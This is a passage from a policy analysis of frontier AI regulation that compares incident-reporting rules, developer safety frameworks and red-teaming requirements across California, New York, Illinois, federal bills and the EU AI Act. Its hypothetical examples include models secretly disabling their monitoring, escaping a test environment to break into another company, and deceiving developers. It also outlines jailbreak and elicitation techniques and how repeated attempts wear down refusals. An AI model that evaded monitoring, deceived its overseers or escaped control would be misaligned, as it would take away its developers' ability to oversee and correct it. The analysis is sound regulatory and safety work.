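| An agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another company; no one is hurt | Reportable only if the deception clause applies | Reportable as loss of control |
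| A model secretly disables its monitoring during ordinary work, showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Reportable | Reportable |
| A model does the same in a test built to provoke it | Not reportable | Not reportable, unless the developer also loses control |

The difference matters most for stolen weights. A thief can run the model on other computers, remove its safeguards with further training and make more copies. The developer cannot recall the model or see what the thief does with it. Under the state laws, the developer must report the theft only once an injury results, and it may never learn that an injury in another country is connected to the stolen model.

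The condition on loss of control would exclude an incident like the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, unless someone was injured or the agents' deception met the fourth test. That test is the only one in the state laws that does not require harm, but it is still hard to meet. The model must deceive its developer, not just a customer, and the developer must judge whether the behaviour shows materially increased catastrophic risk, with little outside information to check that judgement against.

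The earlier bills covered more near misses. SB 1047 would have required reports of specific events that increased the risk of critical harm, according to Inside Global Tech. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists four such events in the original RAISE Act: a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request; the theft, escape or accidental release of its weights; a critical failure of technical or administrative controls; and unauthorised use. These events would have been reportable even if nobody was injured, provided they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

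SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a slightly different definition. Theft of a model's weights also counts if it leads to property damage or loss, and the model can be any foundation model. This version helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it does not widen the developer's duty to report.

### Deadlines and recipients

| Law | Deadline | What starts it | Who receives the report |
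| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| Amended RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 72 hours | Learning enough for a reasonable belief | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
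| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | Learning enough for a reasonable belief | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

A deadline's starting point can matter as much as its length. Suppose a developer's engineers find strong evidence in the logs on 1 March that a model disabled its monitoring, and an investigation confirms it on 10 March. If the evidence was enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, the New York and Illinois reports are due on 4 March. California's SB 53 does not define "discovery", so the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 10 March and has until 25 March to report it there. A regulator might answer that the developer discovered the incident on 1 March, when its engineers found the logs.

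The New York State Senate's text joins its two starting points for the reporting deadline with "or" and does not specify that the earlier one controls if they fall on different days. That is still the sensible reading, because otherwise a developer could extend the deadline by delaying its formal determination. The Illinois General Assembly avoided the problem by using only reasonable belief as the starting point.

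Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes the 72-hour deadline as a significant concession to New York's lawmakers, because Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and would have required a report only after an incident had definitely occurred. But the amendment also adopted California's definition of an incident, which covers far fewer kinds of event than the original act did.

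All four texts also require the developer to alert an authority that can respond, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Filing a form with the usual agency is not enough. In the state laws, however, this rule applies only if the event is already a critical safety incident. If thieves take a model's weights and announce an attack on a hospital for the next day, the rule does not apply on a literal reading, because no one has been hurt yet. A responsible developer would call the police anyway, but the FRONTIER Act would require it to, because the theft already counts as an incident under that bill.

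Each state's reporting form covers the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents, and developers can correct a report as they learn more. The reports are exempt from state public records laws, but the agencies may share them with other parts of government.

The public will instead see annual summaries of anonymised, combined information. California's are due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029. Because so few developers are covered, an anonymous description of one serious incident may identify the company, so the agencies will probably have to keep the summaries vague.

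### Reports on internal use

Large frontier developers must normally submit summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. Because these summaries cover what might go wrong, a developer may have to submit one even if it has had no incidents.

California and New York differ in who controls the reporting schedule, although Cooley describes their requirements as matching. A California developer can specify another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing. It can therefore choose to report once a year unless someone shows that the interval is unreasonable. In New York, the office must agree to the change. The FRONTIER Act likewise requires the under secretary's agreement, and Illinois also refers to its agency's agreement, though less clearly.

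The state duty applies to "any assessment", so the clause itself does not require the developer to make one. That obligation has to come from the developer's framework, which must describe how the developer assesses and manages internal risks, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The state should therefore receive a summary every quarter if the framework commits the developer to quarterly assessments, but it may receive little if the framework commits the developer to little.

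The summaries are confidential and could be officials' only regular source of information about unreleased models. But they are a poor substitute for incident reports, because a developer could accurately describe its general precautions against a model escaping control without mentioning that one had briefly escaped the month before.

### Should near misses count?

Requiring few reports has practical advantages. A small state office can study five serious incidents a year more carefully than 5,000 minor ones. The FRONTIER Act could require a large number of reports because it does not define loss of control and sets no minimum severity. It might cover a coding agent that deletes a folder it was told to leave alone, or an employee who opens a weights file without permission. An injury, by comparison, is fairly easy to verify. Reports of security failures are also sensitive, and an agency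 that stores many of them becomes a target for hackers.

An injury usually comes too late to serve as a warning. In SB 53's findings, the legislature explained that timely reports let the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge in frontier models. Suppose one loss of control in 100 injures someone. On average, the state laws would require developers to report only one of every 100 cases on that ground, though the other 99 could have shown which safeguards were failing. Officials also couldn't tell a developer with no near misses from one with dozens.

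Theft of a frontier model's weights should be reportable even without evidence of further harm, since it is serious, irreversible and probably rare enough not to overwhelm an agency. Loss of control should have to meet some test of severity, but injury is a poor test because it depends partly on luck. The original RAISE Act's requirement of demonstrable evidence of increased risk was a better compromise, even though developers would have disputed when it applied.

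New York may be able to restore part of that approach without another statute, because its office could use its rulemaking power to require reports of stolen weights or serious near misses. Developers could object that the legislature deliberately replaced the broader definition, so the rule would be legally safer if it created a separate report and left the definition of "critical safety incident" unchanged.

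## What testing must a developer do before release?

The three state laws require a large developer to write down how it assesses catastrophic risk, follow what it has written and publish a summary of the results. None of them names a test that a developer must run or a result that a model must achieve before release. If a developer commits in its document to testing whether a model can help design a pathogen, the law requires it to run that test, but a competitor may have committed to less.

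The bills follow four designs:

| Design | Bills | Operative words | Who decides on release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on unreasonable risk | SB 1047, original RAISE Act | No release if there is "an unreasonable risk" of critical harm | The developer, within a limit that a court can enforce |
| Published framework | SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" | The developer, under rules it wrote |
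| Framework with federal minimum rules | FRONTIER Act | "regulations establishing minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" | The developer, under rules it wrote within federal limits |
| Government evaluation | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, American AI Security Act | No deployment without taking part in a federal evaluation (paraphrase) | The developer, once the government has had access to the model |

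### The ban on unreasonable risk

Under SB 1047, a developer had to have a written safety protocol before training a model, and the protocol had to explain how the developer would test it. The tests had to account for the possibility that someone would modify the model to make it more dangerous. Before using or releasing the finished model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm, and put safeguards in place.

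The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm", according to the summary at the head of the bill. The ban would also have covered the developer's own use of the model, except for training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law. A company that wanted to use a new model to write internal software, for example, would have had to assess the model first.

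Deciding when a risk is unreasonable is hard. A court would probably have borrowed from negligence law, where one common approach compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that does $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10 million. A $2 million filter that halves the chance prevents $5 million of expected harm, so releasing the model without it looks unreasonable. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the same filter prevents only $500,000 of expected harm, and leaving it out looks defensible. Developers probably can't tell those two probabilities apart with any existing test.

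New York's original RAISE Act had a similar ban. The *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, quotes it as a prohibition on deploying models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The chart lists the ban under "Strict Liability", which is misleading. Strict liability normally means that a defendant is liable however careful it was, whereas a developer's precautions would have strongly affected whether the remaining risk was unreasonable.

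The original act also required a written safety and security protocol before deployment. In an early version of the bill from the New York State Senate, the protocol had to describe how the developer would test whether the model could be misused, modified, run with more computing power, combined with other software or used to create another frontier model.

Other wording in the act's earlier text would have made the ban easier to comply with. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and the developer's actions had to be a "substantial factor" in it. A developer could have argued that a terrorist attack using its model was possible but not probable.

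New York's 2026 amendment repealed the whole article, including the ban on releasing models of unreasonable risk, and the replacement has no equivalent ban. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after it became law, but Governor Hochul didn't sign the amendment until 27 March. Read literally, those dates mean that the ban was in force for about a week, though it probably had no practical effect.

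### Frameworks that developers write themselves

California's SB 53 replaced the ban with a duty to publish a frontier AI framework. The enacted text, which the legal archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists ten topics that the framework must cover:

1. how the developer uses national standards, international standards and industry best practices;
2. the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses models against them;
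3. the safeguards it applies in response to those assessments;
4. how it reviews the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally";
5. how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. when it updates the framework, and when it considers a model so modified that it needs a new transparency report;
7. how it protects the weights of unreleased models;
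8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. how its internal governance ensures that staff carry all this out;
10. how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

A developer might set a threshold at the point where biology graduates using the model complete twice as many steps of a weapons-related task as they could with a search engine. If a model crosses it in testing, the framework might require filters on dangerous questions and a second round of tests before release. Another developer could use a different task, a higher threshold or a less demanding test, and both frameworks would still cover the second and third topics.

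California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, which leaves it a lot of discretion. A developer that never hires outside testers could probably comply with the fifth topic by writing that it does all its testing itself. New York's amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is stricter because the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten topics. This may make it harder to comply with a page of general principles, though the act does not specify how much detail is enough.

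Some testing is still hard to avoid, because the statutes define a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A document with no method of assessment would not fit that definition, and an attorney general could argue that the developer had not published a compliant framework. But the developer chooses the method, the difficulty of the test and the result that counts as a pass. It need not use red-teaming if it has another way to assess the risk.

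New York's new office could narrow that choice somewhat. It could probably issue rules requiring developers to send it their frameworks and publish more about how they tested a model. Its authority to require a specific test is less clear, because the rulemaking section mentions information but not testing.

### How a promise becomes binding and how it can change

The state laws require developers to comply with their frameworks and penalise those that do not. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

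Large developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with the framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. A developer that skipped a promised test and then reported that it had followed its framework could therefore have committed two violations.

The more specific a promise is, the easier it is to prove a breach. If a framework says that "three outside biologists will test every model for at least 40 hours before release" and only two take part, the attorney general needs little more than the test records to show that the developer broke its promise. If the framework says that the company "will consider external testing where appropriate", it is hard to see what would count as a breach. The developer that makes the most careful promises therefore runs the greatest legal risk, which gives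 cautious lawyers a reason to remove numbers and deadlines from the framework.

A developer may also weaken the promises in its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and can change it at any time without anyone's permission. If a change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statutes set no standard for the justification, so a developer that drops a test could meet the requirement by saying that its competitors do not run it.

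The 30 days allowed for publishing a change could let a developer drop a test on 1 June, release a model on 2 June that would have failed it, and publish the change on 30 June. For four weeks, the published framework would be out of date. The developer could argue that the wording of the amendment clause allows this. A court would have to decide, but the better reading is probably that the developer broke the law, because its main duty is to publish the framework that applies to its models, and an outdated one on its website gives a false impression of how it manages risk. A legislature could avoid the problem by letting a weaker framework take effect only once it is published.

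Even so, the duty to publish has some value, because without the statute a company could drop a test without telling anyone. The company has to put its reasons for a change in writing, and journalists, investors and officials can compare the old and new versions.

### Transparency reports and redactions

The framework covers all of a developer's frontier models. A transparency report covers one model, and the developer must publish it "before, or concurrently with" deployment. The same duty applies when a developer deploys a substantially modified version of an existing model. All three states require the same contents:

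| Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers add summaries of |
| --- | --- |
| Its website | The assessments of catastrophic risk it made under its framework |
| A way for people to contact it | The results of those assessments |
| The model's release date | The extent to which third-party evaluators took part |
| The languages it supports | Other steps taken to follow the framework for this model |
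| The kinds of output it produces, such as text or images | |
| Its intended uses | |
| General restrictions or conditions on its use | |

Nothing in the left column concerns safety testing, and a smaller developer can fit all of it on half a page. The useful information is in the right column, but developers only have to summarize it. For example, a developer can report that it tested whether a model could help with chemical weapons and found the risk acceptable, without publishing the questions, the scores or the number of testers. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable.

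Developers may include the information in a longer document such as a system card, the report on a model's abilities and tests that many already publish at release. The report can come out at the same time as the model, which leaves outsiders no chance to read it and object beforehand. The statutes don't give any agency a review period either.

Developers may redact their frameworks and reports where this is necessary to protect:

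- their trade secrets;
- their cybersecurity;
- public safety;
- the national security of the United States.

They may also redact whatever a federal or state law requires them to keep secret. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without revealing the protected information. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

Some redactions are clearly sensible, such as removing the questions that got a model to explain how to grow a virus. Redactions to protect trade secrets are more doubtful, because a developer might claim that its whole testing method is a trade secret. The developer first decides what to redact, and neither California nor New York requires it to send the state an unredacted version. The attorney general could dispute a redaction in court as unnecessary, but would have to do so without having seen the redacted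 text, at least at first.

### When the duties begin in Illinois

Law firms disagree about when Illinois's transparency reporting starts. American Legal Blogger says transparency reporting and audits both start on 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine gives that date only for the framework and the audits.

The Illinois General Assembly's text of the statute supports the narrower reading. The framework requirement in section 10(a) applies "Beginning January 1, 2028". The audit requirement in section 10(d) applies from the same date, or from 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. Section 10(c), on transparency reports, has no start date of its own, so a report is due for any frontier model that a developer deploys from 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect under section 99.

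Section 10 repeats its first date in the subsection on audits, which suggests that each date applies only to its own subsection. If the first date were meant for everything under the section's heading, "Frontier AI framework", the legislature would have had no reason to repeat it.

In 2027, a large developer's report must summarise assessments made under its framework, but Illinois does not require the developer to have a framework until 2028. This should matter little in practice, because a large developer that operates in California already has a framework, and a framework need not be written for Illinois to meet the Illinois definition. A developer with no framework anywhere would have no such assessments to summarise in 2027, but would still have to produce the basic report.

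### Federal minimum rules

The FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*, 2026) would keep the framework but set minimum requirements for it. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue these requirements within 180 days of enactment and review them at least once a year. Large developers would have to publish a framework within a year of enactment or within 90 days of first qualifying as large, whichever is later.

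How much this would change depends on the under secretary's rules, which must address each topic on the bill's list. That list resembles California's. Under the bill, the rules could require every framework to include tests of biological risk on a version of the model without safeguards, or merely to contain a section on biological risk. The list also says developers must review "such mitigation" before deployment, although no earlier item requires them to describe any. This is probably a drafting error, and the rules could correct it.

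The minimum rules would also restrict amendments to a developer's framework. The developer could still revise it and publish its reasons within 30 days, but could not go below the federal minimum. That is an advantage over the state laws, whose only minimum is the definition of a framework.

The bill's transparency report differs from the states' in several ways:

- **Modified models.** The states let the developer's own framework determine when a modified model needs a new report. The FRONTIER Act gives examples, such as releasing the weights or adding a feature, if the change calls for a new risk assessment.
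- **Redactions.** A developer could also redact its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which might include how its filters work. It would have to send the under secretary an unredacted copy.
- **Confidential customers.** If a developer deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, it could postpone publication until a wider release, provided that the under secretary gets the report on time.
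- **False statements.** The ban would apply only to statements that the developer knows to be inaccurate or misleading, and only in the transparency report. The state bans have no such requirement of knowledge and also cover statements made elsewhere.

The bill has no general ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The nearest equivalent is a standard for the outside organisations that would assess the largest developers. They would judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Under this standard, unlike the negligence comparison above, a model with enormous benefits could pass even if its developer had left out a cheap filter that would have made it safer.

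### Evaluation by the government

Under the other three designs, the developer tests its own model or chooses who does. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to take part in the Department of Energy's evaluation programme before deployment. That requirement alone would not stop a release if the evaluators found a serious danger, though officials would know about it and might use other powers.

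The American AI Security Act has a similar structure, with the National Security Agency as the reviewer. Government evaluators can use classified weapons information, which developers and other private testers are not allowed to see, to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon.

The remaining proposals are not developed enough to compare closely. The SAFE AI Act outline has no operative wording on testing yet. Under the duty of care discussed in the Senate talks, developers would still do the testing, but they would have to be ready to defend it to the Commerce Secretary, who could judge it inadequate.

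### One model from training to release

Suppose a developer called Larkspur had $2 billion in revenue last year. Over the past 36 months, it had $4.5 billion in revenue and spent $4 billion on AI. In 2028 it trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which costs about $278 million in computing at the baseline prices used earlier. Larkspur operates in California, New York and Illinois. It is a large frontier developer under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, but its revenue and spending are too low for the FRONTIER Act's highest tier. The table assumes that every bill is in force and that Larkspur's model counts as advanced under the Risk Evaluation Act.

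| Step | SB 1047 | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Risk Evaluation Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training begins | Safety protocol and shutdown capability already in place | Published framework; disclosure statements filed in New York and Illinois | Published framework that meets the federal rules; federal disclosure statement | No bar on training |
| Internal use begins | Risk assessment and safeguards first; no use if the risk is unreasonable | Review of assessments and safeguards before extensive use, as the framework describes; regular summaries to the states | Review before internal use, as the framework describes; regular summaries to the under secretary | No bar on internal use |
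| Release | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Transparency report by the time of release | Transparency report by the time of release, with an unredacted copy for the under secretary | No release unless Larkspur takes part in the programme |

Now suppose Larkspur's staff test the model in May, before using it for other work. The model guides people without laboratory training through most of the steps of growing a dangerous virus when its safeguards are off, but refuses 95% of such requests when they are on.

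Under SB 1047, Larkspur would have to assess whether the remaining 5% creates an unreasonable risk. If it does, Larkspur could continue to train and evaluate the model but could not let its engineers use it for ordinary work. Its obvious next step would be to strengthen the safeguards. If Larkspur released the model anyway and the attorney general sued, a court would decide whether Larkspur had judged the risk correctly.

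Under the state laws, whether Larkspur can release the model depends on its own framework. If the framework requires the safeguards to block 99% of such requests before release, releasing the model when they block only 95% is a violation. Larkspur can improve the safeguards, delay the release, or lower the requirement to 95% and publish its reasons. If the framework only requires senior managers to weigh the test results, they can do so and release the model. Larkspur must then summarise the finding in its transparency report and must not describe the model as harmless.

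In August, Larkspur gives the model to an outside laboratory for testing. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act don't count this as deployment, because they exclude access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. In September, ten companies pay for early access and use the model in their own products. This is deployment even though the public cannot use the model yet, so the state transparency reports are due that month. The federal report is also due then, unless the ten contracts require confidentiality for security reasons.

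In May, the FRONTIER Act would lead to the same result as the state laws, unless the federal rules set a stricter minimum than Larkspur's framework. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, Larkspur would have to join the programme before the September customers got access. Taking part would meet the condition for deployment, whether government evaluators confirmed what Larkspur's staff found or found that the safeguards fail more than 5% of the time against a skilled attacker.

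### Fixed tests or flexible frameworks?

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that developers should assess their models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists risk assessment and risk mitigation among the four pillars of the state and international rules it examined. People disagree about who decides what counts as a good assessment and what should follow from a bad result.

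Under SB 53, a company writes its own framework, so it can comply by publishing a weak one and following it. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the original RAISE Act was better because it required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models with unreasonable catastrophic risks. The public would then have recourse against a company that failed to protect it. The group also wanted federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce formal standards.

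A California State Assembly committee took a similar view of SB 1047. Its analysis called basic risk assessments, with a ban in extreme cases, "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. Common rules would also make results comparable. If one developer reports that its model passed a 50-question test and another reports that its model passed a different test of 400 questions, a reader cannot tell which model is safer.

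Supporters of flexible frameworks reply that nobody yet knows which tests to require. Newsom called for evidence-based rules when he vetoed SB 1047, and in SB 53's findings the legislature wrote that a transparent "evidence environment" can "leverage industry expertise, and recognize leading safety practices". Under a flexible framework, developers can try different methods, publish what they did and copy what works. A test written into a statute in 2024 might have been too easy by 2026, and developers might have trained their models to pass it without making them safer.

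The risk that tests will become outdated is a strong argument against naming them in a statute, but a weaker one against letting an agency set them, because an agency can replace a test without new legislation. Supporters of flexibility can argue that agencies are also slow and often have fewer specialists than the companies they regulate. The FRONTIER Act's yearly review might lag behind a company that releases several models a year, and the next under secretary could weaken the rules.

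According to another analysis from the California State Assembly, "waiting for stronger evidence of impending risk could leave society unprepared", for example if capabilities advanced suddenly. Transparency also produces less evidence than its supporters hope if developers publish only summaries, choose tests whose results can't be compared, and redact the details.

The ban on unreasonable risk applies to the danger itself, so it avoids the problem of choosing tests. Courts have long applied similar standards to drugs and machines. But a developer can spend millions on testing and still not know whether a court would agree with its conclusion, as the two probabilities in the negligence example show. The ban might also discourage testing, because a developer that looks hard for dangers creates evidence against itself. SB 1047 dealt with this by making the assessment compulsory.

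Minimum rules set by an agency are probably the best of the four designs for now, if they specify the testing conditions and leave the exact questions open. Such rules could name the dangers every developer must test for, require tests both with and without safeguards, and make developers commit in advance to what they will do if a model fails. Developers could keep improving their methods, but none could comply by promising almost nothing. The FRONTIER Act would permit such rules but not guarantee them. A ban on unreasonable risk would also be useful in the clearest cases, such as when a developer finds that its model helps novices make a weapon and releases it without safeguards. Under the three state laws, that release could be legal if the developer's framework allowed it and its report described the finding honestly.

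## What does red-teaming involve, and what can it prove?

Red-teaming began as a military exercise in which officers played the enemy to find weaknesses in their own side's plans. Computer security specialists later used the term for staged break-ins. In AI, a red team tries to make a model do something dangerous, such as explain how to grow a virus or deceive the people who supervise it. Most tests measure how a model usually performs, while a red team looks for the worst result a determined person could get from it.

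The three state laws let each developer decide whether to use red-teaming. European law requires it.

### How an exercise runs

Take Larkspur, the invented developer whose model could guide untrained people through most of the steps of growing a dangerous virus. The exercise behind that finding might have gone like this:

1. Larkspur writes a threat model, which describes who might misuse the model, with what resources and for what purpose. It chooses a lone attacker with $20,000 and no laboratory training.
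2. It recruits eight virologists and four software engineers for four weeks and decides what they may see. They get the ordinary model, a version without safeguards, and the written reasoning that the model produces before it answers.
3. The testers try to draw out the dangerous capability, which specialists call elicitation. They reword questions that the model refused, split a suspicious request into harmless-looking parts, connect the model to a search engine and let it work on a problem for longer.
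4. Virologists who took no part in the questioning grade the answers against a list of 20 steps that an attacker would have to complete. An answer that sounds expert but contains a mistake that would ruin the experiment gets no credit.
5. Larkspur compares the score with a threshold that it set beforehand, correct guidance on 12 of the 20 steps. Without safeguards, the model reaches 15.
6. Managers decide what to do. They might strengthen the safeguards, offer the model only to vetted customers or cancel the release. If they change the safeguards, the team tests the model again.

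Larkspur has to set the threshold before it sees the score. Otherwise managers who want to release the model could decide that 15 steps are acceptable.

The team needs the version without safeguards because a model that refuses to answer may still be able to. A user might find a jailbreak, which is wording that gets past the refusal, and someone who stole the weights could train the model to stop refusing. Larkspur therefore has to test separately what the model can do and how hard its safeguards are to get past.

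Red-teaming results are easy to misread because an attacker can keep trying after a refusal. Larkspur's safeguards refuse 95% of dangerous requests. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 14 attempts is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. With safeguards that refuse 99%, it takes 69 attempts to reach a 50% chance. Real attempts are not independent, since a wording that works once often works again, and Larkspur can close the account of someone who keeps asking about viruses. The time a skilled tester needs to break the safeguards is therefore more informative than the average refusal rate.

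### Benchmarks, uplift trials and security tests

Companies use several other methods alongside red-teaming, and their reports sometimes blur the differences.

| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | The model's score on a fixed set of questions or tasks | The questions may leak into training data, and a good score may not carry over to real work |
| Red-teaming | What skilled people can get the model to do when they adapt to its answers | The result depends on the team |
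| Uplift trial | How much better people perform a task with the model than without it | Slow, expensive and statistically noisy |
| Security test | Whether someone can break into the company and steal the model | It reveals nothing about what the model can do |

An uplift trial is the most direct measure of whether a model helps a novice, because it includes everything that goes wrong when a person tries to follow advice. But it needs many participants. Suppose 30 novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a weapons task using the model, and 30 attempt it using only a search engine. If 12 of the first group and 6 of the second succeed, the model seems to double the success rate, from 20% to 40%. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +43 percentage points, so the result is consistent with the model making no difference. With 300 people in each group and the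 same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 13 to 27 points.

Red-teaming is faster than running a benchmark, and it lets testers follow up on surprises, which a benchmark does not. If the model outputs a useful detail, the testers can spend the next day pursuing it. However, two good teams may get different results from the same model.

Security testing is separate from testing the model because its target is the company. The testers might send staff fake emails or try to copy the model's weights to an outside computer. A developer's security can be weak or strong regardless of how dangerous its model is. The two kinds of testing overlap in the test environment, which has to be isolated from other computers, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

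### Which bills mention red-teaming

| Law or bill | What it calls for | Who tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | A description of how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities | The developer, by a method it chooses |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | The same, within federal minimum rules | The developer |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | "adversarial testing by red teams" | A programme in the Department of Energy |
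| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" | The developer |

Neither *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) nor the Illinois General Assembly's text mentions red teams in its provisions on frameworks and transparency reports, so a developer might argue that a multiple-choice benchmark counts as an assessment. The closest either law comes to adversarial testing is its definition of a critical safety incident, which excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit" it. The legislators evidently knew that developers run such tests but did not require them.

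SB 1047 came closer to requiring red-teaming in substance, because a developer's tests had to account for the possibility that someone would modify the model to make it more dangerous. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act uses the word "red-teaming" only once, in a list of subjects on which states could not impose new duties, but the federal minimum rules could still require it.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report red-team results to the federal government if they were training models above a computing threshold, the same one the state laws use. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the state laws did not restore the requirement.

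The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* has the most explicit language on red-teaming of the American bills. The Energy Department's testers would have to match or exceed the jailbreaking techniques they expect in the real world, and their red teams would need expertise "comparable to sophisticated malicious actors". The Secretary of Energy could demand the model's weights, code and training data, so testers could study its internals as well as prompt it. The programme would also arrange blind evaluations and outside assessments where feasible, and give each developer a formal report on the risks it found.

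The bill is less careful about what the tests should measure. The programme would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include any loss-of-control scenario, defined to cover a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, this definition covers a model that writes 120 words when the user asked for 100. Without a narrower working definition, testers would report a high rate of loss of control for every model on the market.

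### The European rules

*Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act has applied since August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The article does not specify how many testers a company needs, how long they should work or what they should be able to see.

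Those details are in a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign it get less paperwork and a "presumption of conformity" with the act. Article 55, however, lets companies rely on the code to demonstrate compliance but reserves the presumption for those that meet formal European standards. A company that uses neither the code nor the standards must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

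The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* treats red-teaming as one method among several, along with benchmarks, uplift studies and simulations. It asks for more detailed work than any of the American texts:

- **Effort.** Testers must be at least as good at drawing out capabilities as the attackers in the company's own risk scenarios. They must also test the model with tools like those its customers will have. The chapter describes 20 business days or more as appropriate for most risks and methods, which is the four weeks that Larkspur allowed.
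- **Access.** Teams must have adequate access, which may include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough computing power for repeated runs and enough engineers to find software bugs that artificially lower a score.
- **Outside evaluators.** Qualified independent evaluators must test the model as well, unless it is similar to or safer than a model that has already been through the process, or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

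The company may not store or analyse the outside evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission. This protects later tests, since a company that kept the questions could train its next model to pass them.

The chapter also governs what happens after the test. A company must define and justify measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must add a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. If the risk is not acceptable by these criteria, the company must reduce it and assess it again before proceeding. For Larkspur, a model scoring just below the 12-step threshold might still be too risky to release, because a better team could have got it to 13 steps.

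The company still sets its own criteria, as under the American state laws, but it needs measurable tiers. The remaining flexibility is in words such as "adequate", "appropriate" and "state of the art", which a company and the Commission could interpret differently. The requirements are also expensive. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet them.

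### Why finding nothing proves little

If a red team gets a model to produce working instructions for a weapon, it has proved that the model can do so. If the team fails, the model may be safe, or the team may have missed something. The failure is stronger evidence of safety the more likely the team was to find a real danger.

Suppose that, before testing, experts put the chance that a model has a dangerous capability at 20%. A strong team would find the capability 70% of the time if it existed, a weak team only 30% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. After a strong team finds nothing, the chance that the capability exists is

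(0.20 × 0.30) ÷ (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80) ≈ 7%.

After the weak team finds nothing, the chance of a dangerous capability is still about 15%. Both companies could truthfully report that a red team found no dangerous capability, though the company with the stronger team has learned much more. In practice nobody knows the detection rates exactly, so readers have to estimate them from the team's skill, time and access.

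Even a strong team has limited time. Larkspur's 12 testers work about 1,920 hours in four weeks. If 100,000 users each spend an hour trying to break the model after its release, they spend about 52 times as many hours on it as the testers did. Most of them will be less skilled than the testers, but only one of them needs to find a method that works and post it online.

Rare failures are particularly hard to catch. If testers send 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses all of them, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, the testers would have a 97% chance of seeing no failures, but a million similar requests from the public would produce about 100. Even this calculation assumes that the testers' requests resemble those of real attackers.

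Weak elicitation can hide common capabilities as well as rare ones. A model that fails a programming task in one attempt may succeed if it can run its code, read the error messages and try again. Outside developers keep inventing better tools for this, so a model's practical abilities can grow after release even though its weights stay the same.

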